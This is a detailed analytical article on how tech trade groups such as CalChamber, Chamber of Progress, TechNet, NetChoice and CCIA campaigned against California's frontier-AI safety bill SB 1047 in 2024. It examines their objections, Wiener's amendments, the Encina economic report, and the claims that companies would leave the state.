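# The tech trade groups' campaign against California's SB 1047

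## What SB 1047 required and which trade groups opposed it

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. Both houses of the Legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Trade groups fought the bill from March until the veto. They included Chamber of Progress, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA).

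Wiener amended the bill several times in those months, so some objections to the March version no longer applied to the final August version, the only one Newsom had to judge.

### The final text

That version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then took on a developer's duties for the new model.

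From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation counts each year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have moved only with inflation. A startup that trained a model from scratch for $20 million would have stayed outside the law whatever operation counts the agency set.

In early 2024, nobody was known to have built a model above the bill's threshold. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described such systems as substantially more powerful than any that then existed. Both sides were arguing about the next generation of models and about costs that no developer had yet paid.

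SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A final clause added other harms of comparable severity, which left some room for argument. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

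Before training a model covered by SB 1047, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering and put in place the means to shut it down. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for dangerous capabilities and when it would order a shutdown. A named senior employee had to make sure staff followed the protocol. The developer would publish a redacted copy, and the state Attorney General could request the full one.

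Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer then had to take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it in-house for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

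"Reasonable care" is a familiar standard from negligence law. It requires the precautions a sensible developer would take, but not a guarantee of safety. The bill required courts to consider, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies that made similarly powerful models. This comparison could help a developer whose protocol matched its competitors' and hurt one whose protocol was weaker.

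The shutdown duty covered training runs, and derivative models (copies and modified or fine-tuned versions of the original) that the developer controlled. The developer did not have to be able to shut down a copy that someone else had downloaded and was running on their own machines. The duty was therefore narrower than "kill switch", a common phrase in the debate, suggests.

Oversight continued after release. Each year, a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General and, from January 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Employees could take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the developer could not stop them or retaliate. This protection also covered contractors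 and unpaid safety advisers, and it applied to warnings about models too small for the rest of the law.

SB 1047 also imposed duties on operators of large computing clusters, defined as machines linked by very fast networks with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of the minimum size would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days. When a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity and payment method, assess whether they meant to train one, and be able to cut them off.

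SB 1047 gave the Attorney General the power to sue, although an employee who suffered retaliation could also ask a court for an injunction. A violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model with $100 million in training compute, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction over any violation. These terms were tougher than Assemblymember Steve Bennett suggested when he presented the bill on the Assembly floor. He told colleagues that companies would be accountable only if a catastrophe actually happened, according to the transcript that CalMatters published, but an imminent threat was enough for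 the penalty.

SB 1047 also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster open to researchers and startups that could not afford their own. Chamber of Progress commended the idea while opposing the rest of the bill, according to a spring committee analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047*. The final text provided only for a 14-member consortium to draft a plan for the cluster, on the condition that a later state budget funded the work.

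### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and almost no legislators voted against it in the next five months. The Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, and LegiScan's *Votes* shows that two Assembly committees approved it, 8–0 on 18 June and 9–1 on 2 July. Wiener made the last substantial amendments in mid-August. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day.

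The official count of 48–16 comes from the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* used 41–9, the tally announced on the floor, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave 49–15. The counts probably differ because Assembly members may add or change votes until the day's adjournment if the outcome stays the same, under a rule Micheli describes in *Vote Changes in the California Legislature* (2022).

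Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, even after it was amended to win over critics. Trade group lobbying may be part of the reason. But members of California's congressional delegation had also come out against the bill by then, and the vote counts don't show how much each influenced senators.

Five members spoke in the Assembly debate, all in favour. Bennett used his closing remarks to rebut objections that the bill would stifle innovation, that its requirements were vague, and that Congress should handle the matter, though no colleague had raised them on the floor. Assemblymember Jim Wood hinted at where those objections had been circulating when he said that some colleagues had "been lobbied" to wait for the federal government, according to CalMatters' transcript of the debate. Sixteen members then voted no, and thirteen who had answered the morning roll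 call did not vote.

### Two coalitions

The trade groups did not all work together. CalChamber, the state's general business lobby, led the larger part of the early opposition. Its allies included TechNet, a national network of technology executives, and CCIA, an association of computer, communications and internet companies. On 26 March 2024 they sent the Senate Judiciary Committee a joint letter, which CCIA (2024) posted. The five other signatories were the Association of National Advertisers, the California Manufacturers and Technology Association, the Civil Justice Association of California, the Insights Association and the Software and Information Industry Association. Advertisers, manufacturers and market researchers were unlikely to train models costing $100 million each, so their presence suggests that the coalition saw the bill partly as a question of business regulation and liability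 in general.

Ronak Daylami, a CalChamber policy advocate, signed the letter for all eight organisations, each of which listed its own representative. Copies went to Wiener's staff, the committee's consultant, the Senate Republican caucus and the governor's legislative affairs office, which therefore had the coalition's objections six months before the veto. Committee staff summarise such letters for legislators before they vote. The spring analysis in CalMatters' bill record quotes the coalition's letter at length and lists the organisations on each side.

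That list has about forty supporters and nine opponents. The opponents were all trade groups: the eight that signed the March letter, plus Chamber of Progress. The supporters included several small AI companies, such as Imbue and Elicit, so the trade groups did not speak for every AI developer in the state.

Chamber of Progress, which calls itself a "center-left tech industry policy coalition", lobbied lawmakers at hearings and during the amendment process. It also organized a joint letter to the governor, dated 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote, and announced it in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The other signatories were NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses; two regional employers' groups, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group; Engine, which advocates for startups; the Context Fund; and two think tanks, the R Street Institute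 and TechFreedom.

| Coalition | Joint letter | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| CalChamber coalition | 26 March 2024, to the Senate Judiciary Committee | CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA, Association of National Advertisers, California Manufacturers and Technology Association, Civil Justice Association of California, Insights Association, Software and Information Industry Association |
| Chamber of Progress coalition | 28 August 2024, to Governor Newsom | Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, R Street Institute, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, TechFreedom |

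The two letters have no signatory in common. NetChoice is also absent from the spring list of opponents, so it joined the campaign later than CalChamber or TechNet and probably played a smaller part.

It is harder to tell which AI companies stood behind the groups. Neither the March letter nor the August announcement names any member companies. NetChoice and CCIA represented members including Facebook and YouTube before the US Supreme Court in 2024, so Meta and Google had ties to both coalitions that year. But membership is weak evidence of what a company wanted on a particular bill. Chamber of Progress states that its corporate partners cannot vote on or veto its positions, and that it does not speak for individual partners. An association has an interest in saying this, but a company's own letter is still better evidence of its position than a trade group's signature.

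Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill in their own names, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, as did prominent AI researchers including Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. Three advocacy organisations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk backed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, had supported it from the start. In the week of the Assembly vote, Bengio said that companies racing for market share could not be left to "grade their own homework", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

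## March to August 2024: the objections to the bill's text and the amendments

Chamber of Progress wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March 2024, and the CalChamber coalition followed on 26 March. Those two letters contained most of the arguments that the trade groups would use until the veto. Some of the arguments were about real faults in the bill, which Wiener then corrected, and others were about duties that the bill never imposed.

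### Certifying safety before training

The early text relied on a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The developer had to consider whether it could make this determination before training began.

Chamber of Progress (2024) called this "effectively impossible", because nobody knows what a model can do before training it. In a letter that CCIA posted, the CalChamber coalition argued that developers had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had certified that it was safe. The coalition said this "perpetual catch-22" would stop the training of frontier models altogether.

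As Wiener introduced it in February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could make a positive safety determination. If it could not, it could still train the model under safeguards, including cybersecurity, a means of shutdown and a written safety protocol. It then tested the finished model and could try again for the determination. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) pointed out this option in its analysis for the 2 April hearing, and committee staff expected that most developers would be unable to make the determination before training.

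The objection did have some basis. A developer without a determination could not start training if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Developers therefore needed some view of the dangers of a model that did not yet exist. But they had to judge the risk that remained with safeguards in place, which is much easier than proving the model harmless.

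By May, the coalition itself was describing the safeguards route. Wiener had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. In a letter of 8 May, which the Software and Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), posted, the coalition called the change "a distinction without a difference", since a developer without the exemption would face the same requirements as before. That was largely right, but it undercut the catch-22 argument, because a developer who met those requirements could train a model without the exemption. CalChamber nevertheless repeated the argument in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted in June.

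The Assembly committee was more sympathetic to the coalition than the Senate's. Its staff found it confusing that the bill asked developers to assess a model before it existed, and the committee removed the exemption. The coalition is unlikely to have wanted this, because the bill's duties now applied to every covered model, even one its developer could show was harmless.

In August, Wiener amended the bill again so that developers would record their specific tests before release instead of before training. Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it might not be possible to specify tests in advance. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

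### Perjury and penalties

The February text required a developer that made a positive safety determination to certify it under penalty of perjury. Chamber of Progress warned on its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. It said developers would have to imagine every harmful use of their models and could face a perjury charge if they missed one.

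The page also quoted a hypothetical from Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. In it, a hacker asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email, then uses the email to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball suggested that prosecutors might investigate the chatbot's developer for perjury.

*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), from the think tank Brookings, explains that to convict someone of perjury in California, prosecutors must show that the person wilfully stated something as true while knowing it was false. A developer that had failed to foresee the wastewater attack would have made a mistake rather than lied. In July, Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, which had also raised the threat of jail, that "good faith mistakes are not perjury." By late March the bill also protected a developer that made a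 good-faith error in its determination, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

Chamber of Progress also left out an important qualification when it told readers that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that the model "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close" to having one. The June text used almost exactly those words, but it required only "reasonable assurance" of this, and only from developers that wanted the exemption. Brookings noted that the bill said reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

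A better argument against the perjury clause was that an ambitious prosecutor might have used it against a developer. Wiener removed the clause in August. Developers would instead submit "statements of compliance", subject to existing law on false documents. Brookings doubted that this would make much difference, since perjury convictions are rare.

The CalChamber coalition had also objected to the size of the civil penalties and to courts' power to order a model deleted. The maximum percentages stayed the same, but Wiener limited most penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and removed the explicit references to deletion and shutdown as remedies. The trade groups were not solely responsible for these changes, since according to Brookings, the AI company Anthropic had asked for the limit on when the Attorney General could sue.

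### Responsibility for what others do with a model

Both March letters argued that the law should punish people who misuse a model, not the company that built it. The groups had good reason to worry, because the early text treated a model as having a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. A modified copy also remained a "derivative model" however much someone had changed it, so responsibility never passed to the person who made the changes.

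The shutdown duty covered all copies of a model on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which could mean anyone. A developer that had published its model's weights could not have complied.

Wiener said he had never intended this. At a town hall, he said that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised to clarify the text, the news site Transformer reported in *Wiener*. In June the Assembly committee limited the duty for derivative models to those the developer controlled. The wording for the original model remained ambiguous until Wiener added the same limit to it in August.

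Fine-tuning was harder to deal with. Under the bill as it stood in early June, responsibility for a model passed to anyone who fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of its original training compute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but its staff doubted that the new figure was workable either. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one part in 65 million, was enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The original developer would have remained responsible for vastly larger modifications, and the staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

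In August Wiener amended the bill so that responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned a model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This protected people who modified models on small budgets, but, as Consumer Watchdog pointed out, the original developer stayed responsible for all the cheaper modifications.

The amendments reduced developers' responsibility for harm. Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and the bill counted a harm only if the developer had caused or "materially enabled" it. Calvin said the original developer would not be liable if an attacker could have built an equally dangerous model just as easily from scratch.

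The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, sent to legislators on 23 August, questioned the new standard but also used an analogy that didn't fit either change. It compared the bill to a law that made engine designers guarantee that nobody could ever use their engines in a dangerous product, and then held them "automatically liable" for any harm. SB 1047 required no such guarantee and imposed no automatic liability. A fairer analogy would be a law that requires engine makers to take sensible precautions against dangerous uses, and holds them liable only if they fail to do so and their engine materially contributes to the harm.

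The groups had a stronger case on open release. A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, or stop them from removing the safeguards. Brookings cited evidence that removing the safeguards from leading open models of the time took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities was itself a failure of reasonable care. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-source AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face on 8 August, supported responsible development but also feared that the bill would harm the open-source community. It is unclear how much legal risk the bill would have added, because developers may already owe a similar duty under negligence law.

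The coalition had one smaller success on open release. In March it complained that developers would have to report a model's "unsafe" behaviour when the bill did not define "unsafe". By June the bill required them to report only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

### Startups and incumbents

Chamber of Progress claimed in March that the bill would entrench the largest companies by giving "special treatment" to their models and derivatives of those models. The bill did exempt derivative models from most of its duties, but startups could build them too, and an incumbent that trained a new frontier model got no exemption.

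One clause even favoured developers with less capable models. A developer could make a positive safety determination if its model would perform worse on every relevant benchmark than another model that already had such a determination, so a startup slightly behind the market leader could have used the clause.

The early text did pose a problem for startups, though, because it contained no dollar threshold and would have covered smaller companies as computing became cheaper. Wiener told the Senate committee that only a handful of developers would have duties, because a model large enough to be covered cost more than $100 million. At the town hall he said, "We're not looking to cover startups," and announced that he would write the figure into the bill.

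Andreessen Horowitz complained in August that the bill still covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The complaint was fair until Wiener added the $10 million cost condition, because the June text set the fine-tuning threshold in computing operations alone. Brookings nevertheless treated it as a misreading.

Wiener also dropped a provision that he had presented as help for startups. It would have required frontier developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and banned price discrimination. Calvin said that both startups and larger companies had warned of unintended consequences.

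By late August CalChamber was emphasising indirect harm. It argued that startups, small businesses and academics would suffer because they would lose access to the newest models. No cost threshold could resolve that objection, because it depended on whether large developers would stop releasing their models openly.

### Model size as a measure of risk

The CalChamber coalition argued in March that a small model could be more dangerous than a large one, and that the threshold of 10^26 operations would be obsolete within a year. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Wiener's defence that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. The largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations, and tests had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. Nobody could rule out such capabilities in a much larger model without testing it.

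This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the bill equated size with risk. The bill used size to determine which models a developer had to test, and the tests would show whether a particular model was dangerous. But this doesn't address the complaint about small models, which the bill did not cover.

The early text looked beyond size by also covering models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The coalition criticised this clause as hopelessly unclear, and the Senate committee agreed that it lacked clarity. The clause was gone by June. In August CalChamber criticised the bill for its focus on "computing power and cost rather than capability". Both complaints may be fair, but removing the clause to satisfy the first would have left the bill open to the second.

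The Assembly committee responded by letting a state body update the operation counts from 2027. Its staff thought a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. The European Union had already set a comparable threshold at 10^25.

The dollar threshold was a bigger weakness. If training with 10^26 operations cost just over $100 million and the price of computing then halved, the same training run would cost about $50 million and the bill would no longer cover the model. The committee's staff acknowledged that the Legislature might have to change the dollar figure, since the state body could not. The amendment that protected startups therefore made the size problem worse, because the bill would have covered fewer powerful models as they became cheaper to train. Newsom later used the argument about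 model size in his veto message.

In its August letter to Newsom, which NetChoice (2024) posted, the Chamber of Progress coalition argued that an "average market price" would be hard to establish because cloud customers negotiate individual prices and discounts. This was a real ambiguity for a model that cost close to $100 million, but it mattered much less for one that cost several times as much. The June text also let developers make their own reasonable estimate.

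### Were the harms speculative?

In its March letter, Chamber of Progress said the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction" about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". The Senate committee's staff replied that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Their support shows that the concern was respectable, but it is not evidence that any model could cause such harm.

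In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Representative Zoe Lofgren on 11 August that the bill was about new pathogens and cyberattacks on power grids or banks, not "Terminator" scenarios. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a potential threat from their models. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens.

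In their August veto letter, the groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" and wrote that nobody had yet misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties. But the bill targeted models more powerful than any that existed, so the absence of past disasters was weak evidence that those models would be safe.

The groups also quoted research as finding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. Even if this were correct, it would not answer the case for the bill, because SB 1047 dealt with harms far short of extinction, and most of its examples involved people misusing a model. A model that learns nothing after its training can still explain to a hostile user how to make a weapon if its training data included the relevant knowledge.

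The CalChamber coalition's statements fit badly with Chamber of Progress's claim that the threats were imaginary. In March the coalition wrote of the "very real risks posed by small but malicious models". In August, arguing against holding the original developer of a model liable, it warned that someone else could fine-tune the model on data about biological or nuclear weapons that the developer had never used.

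### A task for the federal government

CalChamber's coalition wanted the federal government to set the rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required companies to notify the government when they trained models that posed serious risks, and to share their safety test results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was working on guidelines. The coalition argued that a separate California law would create confusion and add to a patchwork of state rules.

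The Senate committee's staff found more overlap than conflict between the bill and federal policy. The bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the executive order, and leading companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models before release. But the coalition was right that the bill went further. The order required companies to report, while SB 1047 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk and would have let the state sue.

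Wiener replied that waiting for Congress meant waiting indefinitely. He told Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok ban, "Congress has not passed major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks". California had already acted alone on data privacy and net neutrality.

Wiener had complained about the lack of federal legislation. CalChamber answered in its floor alert that the federal government "IS acting" and pointed to draft NIST guidance from July. Wiener had cited NIST's July draft on misuse of these models to show that developers had standards to follow. The guidance supported his point better than CalChamber's because it was a federal agency's draft, not legislation.

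The groups did get one change here. In March the coalition had warned that a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would write rules that clashed with federal ones. In August Wiener removed the division from the bill and gave its main remaining tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency.

Chamber of Progress also objected on constitutional grounds, arguing that computer code is protected speech and that the bill would unlawfully restrain people from creating it. Wiener had rejected a licensing system, so developers would not have needed the state's permission to train or release a model. The bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk might still have led to a lawsuit.

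### The floor alert of 23 August

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions of the bill dated 19 and 22 August. In an alert on 23 August, CalChamber conceded that recent amendments had "touched on" perjury and the timing of training, but said they failed to address most of its core concerns. It argued that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix a bill that was "broken at its core".

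The concession was too small. Wiener had also removed the proposed regulator from the bill, along with the duty to shut down copies of a model outside its developer's control, and had narrowed the rules on penalties, incident reports and fine-tuning.

The alert was also wrong about parts of the bill. CalChamber claimed that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, but a phishing campaign would have counted only if it caused catastrophic damage. CalChamber also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the possibility of critical harm. Such a release could be reasonable under a reasonable care standard, although developers could not be sure how much care a court would expect.

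The objections about open release, model size and federal responsibility remained. So did the most basic objection, that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the technology itself. Meeting it would have meant abandoning the bill. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, a sponsor of the bill, had answered it at Wiener's town hall, arguing in effect that laws against mass murder would not stop a terrorist group with a sufficiently powerful model.

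## August 2024: the claim that AI companies would leave California

Wiener could answer many objections by changing the bill, but no amendment could settle the prediction that AI companies would leave California if it became law. The claim began as a minor point near the end of a letter of 26 March, in which CalChamber (2024) wrote that inconsistent state rules would hamper AI innovation in California, "encouraging developers to move into other states". CalChamber gave no evidence for this and named no developer that was thinking of moving.

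Chamber of Progress emphasized the idea much more. On 11 March, Chamber of Progress (2024) told senators that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". On its campaign page, it wrote that the bill would encourage tech companies to "flee the state" and take their tax revenue with them. It also called the threat of perjury charges "a surefire way to force developers to flee California". Wiener removed that threat in August by deleting the perjury clause.

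By August the claim had spread beyond the trade groups. Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. She saw "a real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions" or not release their models in California (Lofgren 2024). Her example was Meta, which had recently decided not to release advanced multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in Europe because of the rules there.

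Lofgren's warning was milder than Chamber of Progress's, because a company can incorporate elsewhere or withhold a product from California without leaving the state. Many companies with headquarters in California have incorporated in Delaware without moving their staff there, and Meta had kept a product out of Europe.

CalChamber (2024) publicised Lofgren's letter two days later. She and seven colleagues in Congress then made the same prediction in a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. On 21 August OpenAI (2024) quoted her warning in a letter to Wiener, but turned the risk she had described into a forecast, writing that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI added no evidence for this and didn't say that it would leave California itself.

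Bloomberg's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported the closest thing to evidence that a company had changed its plans. An unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's property plans said the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation in California. This was one anonymous source describing a delay, while OpenAI was lobbying against the bill. Still, it suggests that companies might stay in California but expand more elsewhere, which is a more plausible risk than a mass departure.

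The trade groups made a version of that argument in letters to Newsom. The Chamber of Progress coalition warned in its veto letter that the bill's ambiguity would "chill investment and innovation" (posted in R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*). On 6 September, CalChamber (2024) told Newsom that the bill would drive investment to other tech hubs in the United States and abroad.

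### The Encina report

The campaign's main economic evidence was Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a six-page slide report dated 12 August 2024. The consulting firm concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or move out of state because of SB 1047. CalChamber publicised the findings on 21 August in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

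Neither document names a client, but it was almost certainly the California Foundation for Commerce and Education, a research group affiliated with CalChamber. The foundation lists the report as one of its own. A year earlier, CalChamber's *Economic Analyses Assess Job Loss, Budget Impact of Job Killer Bills* said that Encina had analysed two employment bills "on behalf of" the foundation. Loren Kaye, the contact for the August announcement, ran the foundation from 2006 until the end of 2024, according to CalChamber's *CFCE Names New President* (2025).

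CalChamber didn't tell its readers any of this. It called the report "a recent analysis", which made the report look like outside support for the coalition's position. The connection doesn't make the figures wrong, and Encina took most of them from outside sources such as Forbes, Crunchbase and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The problem is with the conclusions Encina drew from them.

| Encina's figure | What it measures |
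|---|---|
| 32 of 50 companies | Californian companies on Forbes's April 2024 list of the most promising private AI companies |
| $27.4 billion | Investment in Bay Area AI startups in 2023 |
| 111,259 jobs | California jobs in 2023 in physical, engineering and life sciences research, except nanotechnology and biotechnology |
| $1.86 billion | State income tax from those workers in 2023, if all of them filed as single people |
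| $17.6 billion | Estimated state capital gains tax in 2023, from AI and everything else |

All of these figures describe what California already had. To show what the state would lose, Encina needed to estimate how much of the industry the bill would drive out, and it didn't try. Every 1 percent of the research sector that left would have taken about 1,100 jobs and $19 million a year in income tax with it, but Encina gave no reason to expect a loss of 1 percent rather than 50 percent or zero.

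Encina wrote that the loss was "difficult" to quantify because the AI industry was so new. That may be true, but Encina had given figures for other bills. In 2022 it estimated that a bill for a 32-hour working week would eliminate between 340,600 and 1.02 million jobs, according to CalChamber's *Economic Impact Study Estimates Job Losses*. In 2023 it estimated that another Wiener bill, on arbitration, would eliminate 4,600 to 18,300 jobs. It assumed that the bill would delay employment disputes by at least a year and that the average dispute was worth $306,856. Those assumptions may have been poor, but legislators could dispute them, and the SB 1047 report has no equivalent assumptions.

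The job count is also a bad measure of the AI industry. Encina chose the category because it includes companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also includes laboratories that study chemistry or medicine. It probably leaves out many AI engineers, since large software companies are usually classified in other categories.

The $27.4 billion investment figure has a similar problem. It covered 803 deals averaging about $34 million each, well below the bill's $100 million threshold for a new model. Most of the funded startups were therefore unlikely to train a covered model from scratch, although some might have built on models that larger companies released.

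Encina made at least one plain arithmetic error. It described the rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion over ten years as a 32 percent increase, when the increase was about 132 percent. CalChamber repeated the mistake. The error understated the growth, so it hardly helped the campaign, but it suggests that nobody checked the report carefully.

Two other figures in the report are difficult to reconcile. Encina wrote that the 32 Californian companies on the Forbes list had received 91.1 percent of all AI funding in the world, but also that all American AI startups drew 73 percent of AI investment in 2023. The figures cover different periods, but the first is still hard to believe. It may be their share of the money raised by the fifty companies on the list.

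The figures for job postings differ even more. According to one source that Encina cited, Bay Area companies accounted for 59 percent of American AI job postings. According to another, all of California had 15.31 percent, ahead of Texas with 7.89 percent and New York with 5.29 percent. The sources must have been counting different things. CalChamber's announcement included the 59 percent figure but not the 15.31 percent one.

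Encina gave thin reasons for expecting companies to leave. It argued that startups could not be sure the $100 million threshold excluded them, because researchers' salaries or the cost of data might count toward it, and that more startups would cross the computing threshold as hardware improved. It took both points from a June interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, an opponent of the bill.

Neither point was strong by August. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had already described the threshold as $100 million "in computing power", which does not include salaries or data. Its staff wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous". Better hardware would not have brought startups under the bill, because the dollar threshold still applied. Encina's one fair question was whether a company that fine-tuned someone else's model had to count the cost of the original.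 Wiener dealt with it later that week by setting the separate $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

For larger companies, Encina pointed to a 2023 attack that got several leading chatbots to produce objectionable content despite their safeguards. It inferred that developers might be unable to affirm that their models posed no unreasonable risk. This difficulty was real, but it came from the technology, so a developer in Austin would have had it too.

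Most of the report is much more cautious than its main conclusion. Encina wrote that established companies "could" face uncertainty, that developers "might" be unable to affirm that a model was safe enough, and that moving to another state "could be attractive". It wrote that substantial portions of the industry "will" close or leave only in the key findings, and it did not explain the change.

The report was also out of date by the time CalChamber publicised it. Wiener had announced his last major amendments on 15 August, three days after the date on the report. CalChamber did not tell readers that Encina had analysed an earlier version of the bill.

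On 21 August, the California Chamber of Commerce repeated Encina's count of 32 out of 50 leading companies. Two days later, in its floor alert, it raised the number to 35, which it used again in September. It gave no source for the higher figure either time. Newsom used the figure of 32 in his veto message.

In the September letter, CalChamber also wrote that California risked losing future tax revenue "in the realm of tens of millions of dollars". Encina had not estimated what the bill would cost. Even $90 million would be less than 5 percent of the income tax that Encina attributed to the research sector alone. If CalChamber believed its estimate, it was no longer predicting that California would lose anything close to substantial portions of the industry.

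### Would moving have helped?

Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on 11 August that people had made similar claims whenever California passed a law to protect the public, including its data privacy law, and that these predictions "have consistently proven false".

He cited no study, but for AI companies, Encina's figures support his claim. California passed the privacy law in 2018, and five years later Bay Area startups received 52.6 percent of the world's investment in AI startups. The privacy law may still have had economic costs. CalChamber has published a report forecasting that new rules proposed under it would reduce jobs and tax revenue, but that could happen without an industry leaving the state.

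Wiener's general claim is more open to dispute. *California at a Crossroads* (2026), from the free-market Pacific Research Institute, refers to an "exodus of businesses and families" that the institute documented in 2021. It attributes much of the exodus to how expensive the state has become.

The privacy law is also only a rough guide to SB 1047. It applies to many kinds of businesses, and personal data is often secondary to what they do, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed a handful of developers to lawsuits over their main product. With so few companies involved, the departure of one or two could have mattered a great deal, and an industry's record of staying in California is little help in predicting what one company would do.

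In his second and stronger argument, Wiener wrote that the bill's duties applied to any developer that did business in California, wherever it was based. A company that moved to Texas would still have had those duties unless it also gave up all its business in California, which Wiener called the fifth largest economy in the world. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI repeated the claim that companies would leave, Wiener called it a "tired argument" and made the same point again.

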